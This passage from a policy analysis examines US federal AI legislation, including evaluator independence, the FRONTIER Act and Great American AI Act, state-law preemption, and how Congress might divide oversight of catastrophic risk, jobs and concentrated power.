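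The bill would also make licensed evaluators immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except when their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Some immunity may be necessary, because a single claim could bankrupt a small organisation and few would take the work without protection. But immunity also removes one reason for evaluators to be careful, which makes the government's power to revoke licences more important.

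The best evidence on how to fix this conflict of interest comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

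Anthropic suggests similar remedies for AI. A government agency could rate evaluators on the rigour of their reasoning and randomly assign the best ones to developers. A shared industry fund could pay them, so that no single developer controlled their income. These measures work best together, since an evaluator assigned at random might still try to please a company that paid it directly.

A cooling-off period would stop evaluators from going straight to work for a company they had assessed. Without one, an evaluator who hoped for a job at a developer might hesitate to criticise it. But few people outside frontier developers have the experience evaluators need, and a long ban would discourage some qualified people from applying. Disclosing shareholdings would also help, because former employees may still own part of their old company. Mehta would let developers' staff join the expert groups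 that respond to reported dangers, but under recusal rules.

Checking an evaluator's work is harder in AI than in pollution control, because an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again but nobody can directly measure the chance of a catastrophe. Officials can still repeat some tests, such as expert attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce an evaluator's findings, similar to the repeated measurements in Gujarat.

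The Institute for Security and Technology asks whether private evaluators are necessary. With so few developers, government employees could do the assessments, perhaps sooner and with more independence from industry. But this would give the administration more power, because it could then both declare a model dangerous and block it. It would be safer for randomly assigned private evaluators to assess the model, officials to decide whether to seek a restriction, and a judge to review it.

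### Whether a lack of rules concentrates power more

Supporters of regulation argue that leaving developers alone would concentrate power more than any of these rules would. Companies alone would decide what to build and what to tell the public, and the leading company could keep its best models for its own use. The government could also still intervene without a law. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, opposes requiring government approval before release, but considers the White House's informal control of models worse in some ways. Under a formal system, the government would at least have to give public reasons and allow appeals.

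The events of June support this argument as it applies to government power. The evidence about company power is weaker. Disclosure rules can show outsiders how far ahead a developer is, but they don't reduce its lead.

Better evidence could settle much of the dispute. To test the claim about costs, researchers could measure what developers just above the spending threshold pay to comply, and whether companies just below it avoid growing. A fall in the number of new developers would not prove the claim, because rising chip costs could have the same effect. To test the case for limiting open weights, investigators would need to record which models attackers used. The case would be stronger if most serious attacks relied on open-weight models with their safeguards removed, but limits would achieve little if attackers mostly used commercial models.

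Researchers could look for political abuse by comparing how officials treated similar models from companies with different relationships to the White House. They would have to include informal requests as well as formal orders, because officials could otherwise hide favouritism by never putting it in writing. For company power, the most useful figure would be the gap between each developer's best internal model and the best one outsiders can use, measured before and after a disclosure law took effect. Companies and agencies now hold most of these records and have little reason to publish them.

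## One law for all three harms or several

A legislature that wants to prevent catastrophes, cushion job losses and limit concentrations of power can put all three goals into one AI law or write a law for each. Separate laws can fit each harm better, but Congress may pass the first and never pass the others. A federal law on one harm could also override state laws on the other two.

### Tinbergen's rule

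The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen made the classic argument for separate tools in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952), which is that a government with several independent targets generally needs at least as many independent instruments.

Suppose a government's only policy is a limit on AI training that it can tighten in steps. Each step lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and saves 50,000 jobs. If the government wants to lower the chance by 0.5 points and save a million jobs, it needs 5 steps to meet the safety target and 20 to meet the jobs target. Stopping at 5 saves only 250,000 jobs, while going to 20 gives up far more of AI's benefits than the safety target requires.

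A second instrument solves the problem, as long as it affects safety and jobs in a different proportion from the first. For example, if each unit of a tax credit for retaining workers also saves 50,000 jobs but has no effect on catastrophes, the government can combine 5 steps of the limit with 15 units of the credit.

Tinbergen's rule is about policy instruments, and one statute can contain many of them, as the EU's AI Act does. The rule is therefore a reason not to use one compute threshold or one blocking power for every harm, but it doesn't imply that Congress needs three bills.

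The other reasons for separate laws are practical. Different harms need different expertise, and a short bill gives opponents less to object to. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state proposals on AI had stalled while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. But this is stronger evidence against strict bills than against broad ones. California's SB 1047 dealt only with catastrophes, and the governor still vetoed it.

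### The case for a joint law

The same few companies and the same capabilities drive all three harms. A model that can do a software engineer's work for a week without help could carry out a cyberattack, replace engineers, or speed up its developer's research until rivals can't catch up. One set of tests could inform policy on all three. Three agencies working separately would each need access to the model, secure computers and scarce technical staff.

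Remedies for one harm can also worsen another. A developer that keeps a dangerous model to itself to prevent misuse also gains power, which an agency responsible only for misuse would have no reason to consider.

Supporters of a joint law also worry that goals left for later will never become law. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate. Suppose 45 senators want a safety law and 45 want a jobs law, with 30 wanting both. Each bill would fail on its own. A combined bill would get 60 votes if the senators who want only one part accept the other in exchange, but only 30 if they refuse.

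Congress may also have only one chance to bargain with the developers. Developers want a single national standard instead of many state ones, and Congress can offer it in return for duties they would otherwise resist. Once Congress has granted that standard in a safety law, developers have less reason to accept a later law on jobs or competition.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

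Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act ran to 269 pages, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *US Federal*. Its four titles covered frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. The narrower FRONTIER Act, which they introduced seven weeks later, kept the core provisions on frontier AI. The table compares the two bills, based on *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* and *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), both from Trahan's office.

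| Subject | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits and licensed evaluators | The same, plus emergency orders |
| Whistleblowers | A ban on retaliation, with double back pay | No provision |
| Fraud | Higher maximum fines when criminals use AI | No provision |
| Jobs | A full title, mostly on education and data | No provision |
| Concentration of power | A study of government pressure on AI companies, and public computing for researchers and small companies | Limits on emergency orders |

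Even the broad draft did little about concentration of power. Its study was about officials who pressure AI companies to censor content, and the draft had no rule against a developer using its best model to dominate other industries.

The boundaries between congressional committees probably explain some of the narrowing. In *What They’re Saying*, Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office described the FRONTIER Act as an updated version of the "Commerce-focused portions" of the draft. Both sponsors sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received the bill along with the Science Committee. A workforce title would normally also involve the Education and Workforce Committee, and higher fines for fraud would involve the Judiciary Committee. The sponsors may therefore have dropped these subjects because other committees handle them, not because they thought the harms mattered less. Representative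 Jay Obernolte's office still presents the bill as part of the broader framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

The new version was much more popular with AI safety groups. The House Democratic Commission on AI had opposed the June draft within hours, and LawAI had said Congress should not pass it as written. In July, LawAI's Charlie Bullock called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". But the sponsors had also added the emergency power and changed the bill to override fewer state laws, so the shorter list of subjects may explain little of the praise.

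Splitting the work has not yet produced a law. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill to write the government's AI standards centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Like the other AI bills that had cleared committee, it had not reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that Congress has not passed when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will expire, and its sponsors will have to start again.

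### One evaluation for several harms

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a different combination in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which would evaluate models for all three harms. The Department of Energy would test the most advanced models and collect data on the likelihood of several kinds of incident, including loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets.

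The bill left most of the remedies for later. Developers would have to take part before deploying a model, or pay at least $1 million a day, but a poor result would not by itself keep a model off the market. The department would use what it learned to recommend permanent rules to Congress within about a year. Waiting to set remedies makes sense if legislators agree that they need information but disagree about what to do with it.

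The weakness is that laboratory tests can measure some of these harms much better than others. Testers can find out whether a model does a paralegal's tasks as well as a person, but not whether law firms will dismiss paralegals or take on more cases, because that depends on prices, clients and managers. Competition is harder still to test, since a company's market power depends on its contracts and rivals as well as its model. An energy department would need data from labour and competition agencies to say anything useful about jobs or market power.

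The senators supported a joint evaluation but wrote the remedies as separate bills, apparently because that was easier. In October 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. The following month, Hawley joined Senator Mark Warner on a bill that would require companies to report layoffs caused by AI.

### Amodei's five policy areas

Anthropic's Dario Amodei also favours separate policies, though he wants governments to work on them all now. His June 2026 essay divides the subject into public safety, economic and tax policy, scientific innovation, the balance of power between the state and society, and geopolitics. He would let governments block a model only on public safety grounds, and only for the four risks that Anthropic wants developers to test for, so officials couldn't use this power to protect jobs.

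That limit is a good reason to write separate laws. Nearly every capable model threatens somebody's job, so an official who could block models on economic grounds would have a pretext for acting against almost any developer.

The division assumes that a problem and its solution mostly fall in the same area. Amodei recognises some exceptions. Faster drug approval could help defend against biological attacks, and economic growth could pay for income support. But the power of AI companies doesn't fit well in any area. Amodei raises it at the end of his discussion of the state, where he points back to the public safety rules as one answer. Those rules would give outsiders more information about developers, but none of the four risks they cover is a company becoming too powerful. His other answer is for companies to adopt internal checks like Anthropic's trust. The essay doesn't propose a law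 aimed directly at this harm.

The division also assumes that Congress can deal with five areas at roughly the same time. Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act on one issue. If it spent two years on each area in turn, it would finish the last in 2036. He hopes the public backlash against unregulated AI has made legislators unusually willing to act, and thinks many of his proposals appeal to both parties. Anthropic published detailed proposals alongside the essay for only the first two areas, so the other three would start further behind.

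### How a safety law could cancel other protections

A federal law can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't. A ceiling can affect goals that the federal law doesn't address. If Congress passed a law about catastrophes that also barred states from regulating AI development at all, a state law on training data would lose its force and no federal rule would replace it.

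In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. President Trump returned to the idea in December with an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. The order could not repeal any state law, so it also called for federal legislation to override state laws that conflicted with national policy. Its main example of a bad law was Colorado's, which addresses algorithmic discrimination rather than catastrophic risk.

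The White House then published a framework for Congress in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. States would keep general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. Ball's draft statute similarly would have the federal government regulate developers and states regulate people who use AI. He argues that conflicting state rules on design and testing fragment safety practices and are especially hard on startups and open-source communities.

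This division is reasonable for many harms, since a state can regulate an employer's use of hiring software without telling the developer how to train it. It works less well when the harm starts in training. If a company trains a chatbot to agree with users so that they keep talking to it, the state could sue after someone was hurt but could not require the company to train it differently.

The June draft used the same boundary, with a three-year limit. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office said in its *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act* that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", or replaced by similar federal duties. The draft would not have fully replaced two other California laws. AB 2013 makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and the draft had no equivalent for smaller developers. Part of SB 942 requires large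 AI companies to watermark synthetic images, audio and video, and the draft offered only voluntary federal standards. Both laws deal with diffuse harms, so a bill written mainly around catastrophe would have weakened protection against those harms.

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". That was an exaggeration, because the draft preserved general civil rights and privacy laws and any state rules on how people use AI.

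The three-year limit would have forced Congress to reconsider. But Roll Call reported that the federal standards centre's authority would end after three years too. If Congress then failed to act, states would regain their powers just as the federal system lost the office that ran it.

The FRONTIER Act overrides fewer laws but has no time limit. According to the U.S. House text, states could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits related to it, or incident reporting. The table shows the likely effects of the FRONTIER Act and the November outline of the SAFE AI Act on four kinds of state law.

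| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks for catastrophic risk | Overridden for three years | Overridden indefinitely | Survives, and can be stricter |
| Training data summaries | Overridden for three years | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Reports of chatbot failures that harm adults | Probably survives | In doubt | Probably survives |
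| Rules on how employers use AI | Survives | Survives | Probably survives |

The doubt about chatbots comes from the third area, incident reporting. The bill limits the first two areas to catastrophic risk, but it defines incident reporting to include any "material failure of a safety mitigation". A state might therefore be unable to make a developer report that a chatbot's suicide safeguards had failed. The exception is when the user was a child, because the bill protects laws about minors. A court could decide that Congress meant only frontier incidents, but ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* warns that the wording could reach laws protecting patients and consumers. Congress could fix this by adding the word "catastrophic".

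A larger gap is that the federal duties apply only to developers that have crossed the compute threshold, while the override applies to laws about any AI model. If a developer built a dangerous model just below the threshold and had never trained a larger one, it would have no federal duty to publish a safety framework, and California could not require it to publish one.

The timing creates another gap. ARI points out that the override would take effect immediately, while large developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. In the meantime, a developer could withdraw its California framework before publishing a federal one. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until their replacements are ready. That would add very little work for developers, since they already comply with the state laws.

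The SAFE AI Act would avoid these gaps by setting a minimum standard. Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, told the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs that the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Developers might then face several sets of rules, but on catastrophic risk those rules are already fairly similar. CSIS found that the same four measures, including a requirement for safety frameworks, recur in state and international proposals. The case for a single standard is stronger for detailed rules on AI use, which affect many more companies and vary more between states. The federal proposals would leave most of those rules to the states.

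### Who would oversee what

An executive agency would enforce any new law, while congressional committees would write later laws and investigate the agency. Committees and agencies need not be divided the same way, so there could be one AI committee and several agencies, or several committees and one agency.

The FRONTIER Act would give most of the work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that one line in the definitions creates the position. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official without a Senate vote. The official would have 180 days to issue three sets of regulations. The June draft gave its standards centre $100 million a year, up from $15 million, and special powers to hire experts, but the later bill has no equivalent section. Such an office would struggle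 to oversee catastrophic risk, and would struggle more if it also had to oversee jobs and competition.

Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming House Speaker, has also promised an inquiry into the chipmaker Nvidia and alleged abuse of power at the Commerce Department, according to Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026). Members of the new majority may hesitate to let that department block AI models.

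In the Senate, the dispute is about committees. In September, Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan select committee on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper made a similar proposal on November 19 in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who are competing to lead the Senate's new Democratic majority (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). In it, he addresses safety, entry-level jobs, inequality and competition together, and suggests considering a ban on recursive self-improvement. The select committee would work alongside the existing ones.

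In *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, Giella (2026) reports that Van Hollen prefers a joint committee of both chambers, with a stronger role for existing committees. His plan combines independent evaluation and developer liability with measures on data centre costs, export controls and the AI industry's finances. He also wants a Senate vote on the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a competition bill, so he would use separate bills for at least some of these goals.

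A select or joint committee could notice when a safety bill weakened competition, or when a jobs bill required data that another agency already had. How much it could do about this would depend on its powers, since some special committees can send bills to the floor while others can only investigate and recommend. If the new committee could only recommend, a broad AI bill would still have to pass through each of the existing committees responsible for part of it. Even the narrow FRONTIER Act would send its emergency orders to four committees, none of them responsible for labour.

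Nuclear power shows the risk of giving one body too much responsibility. From 1946, one joint committee of Congress handled nearly all nuclear legislation, and one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, came to both promote the industry and regulate its safety. Critics thought the committee and the agency had become too close to the companies they oversaw. Congress split the agency in 1974, giving safety to a separate regulator, and abolished the committee in 1977.
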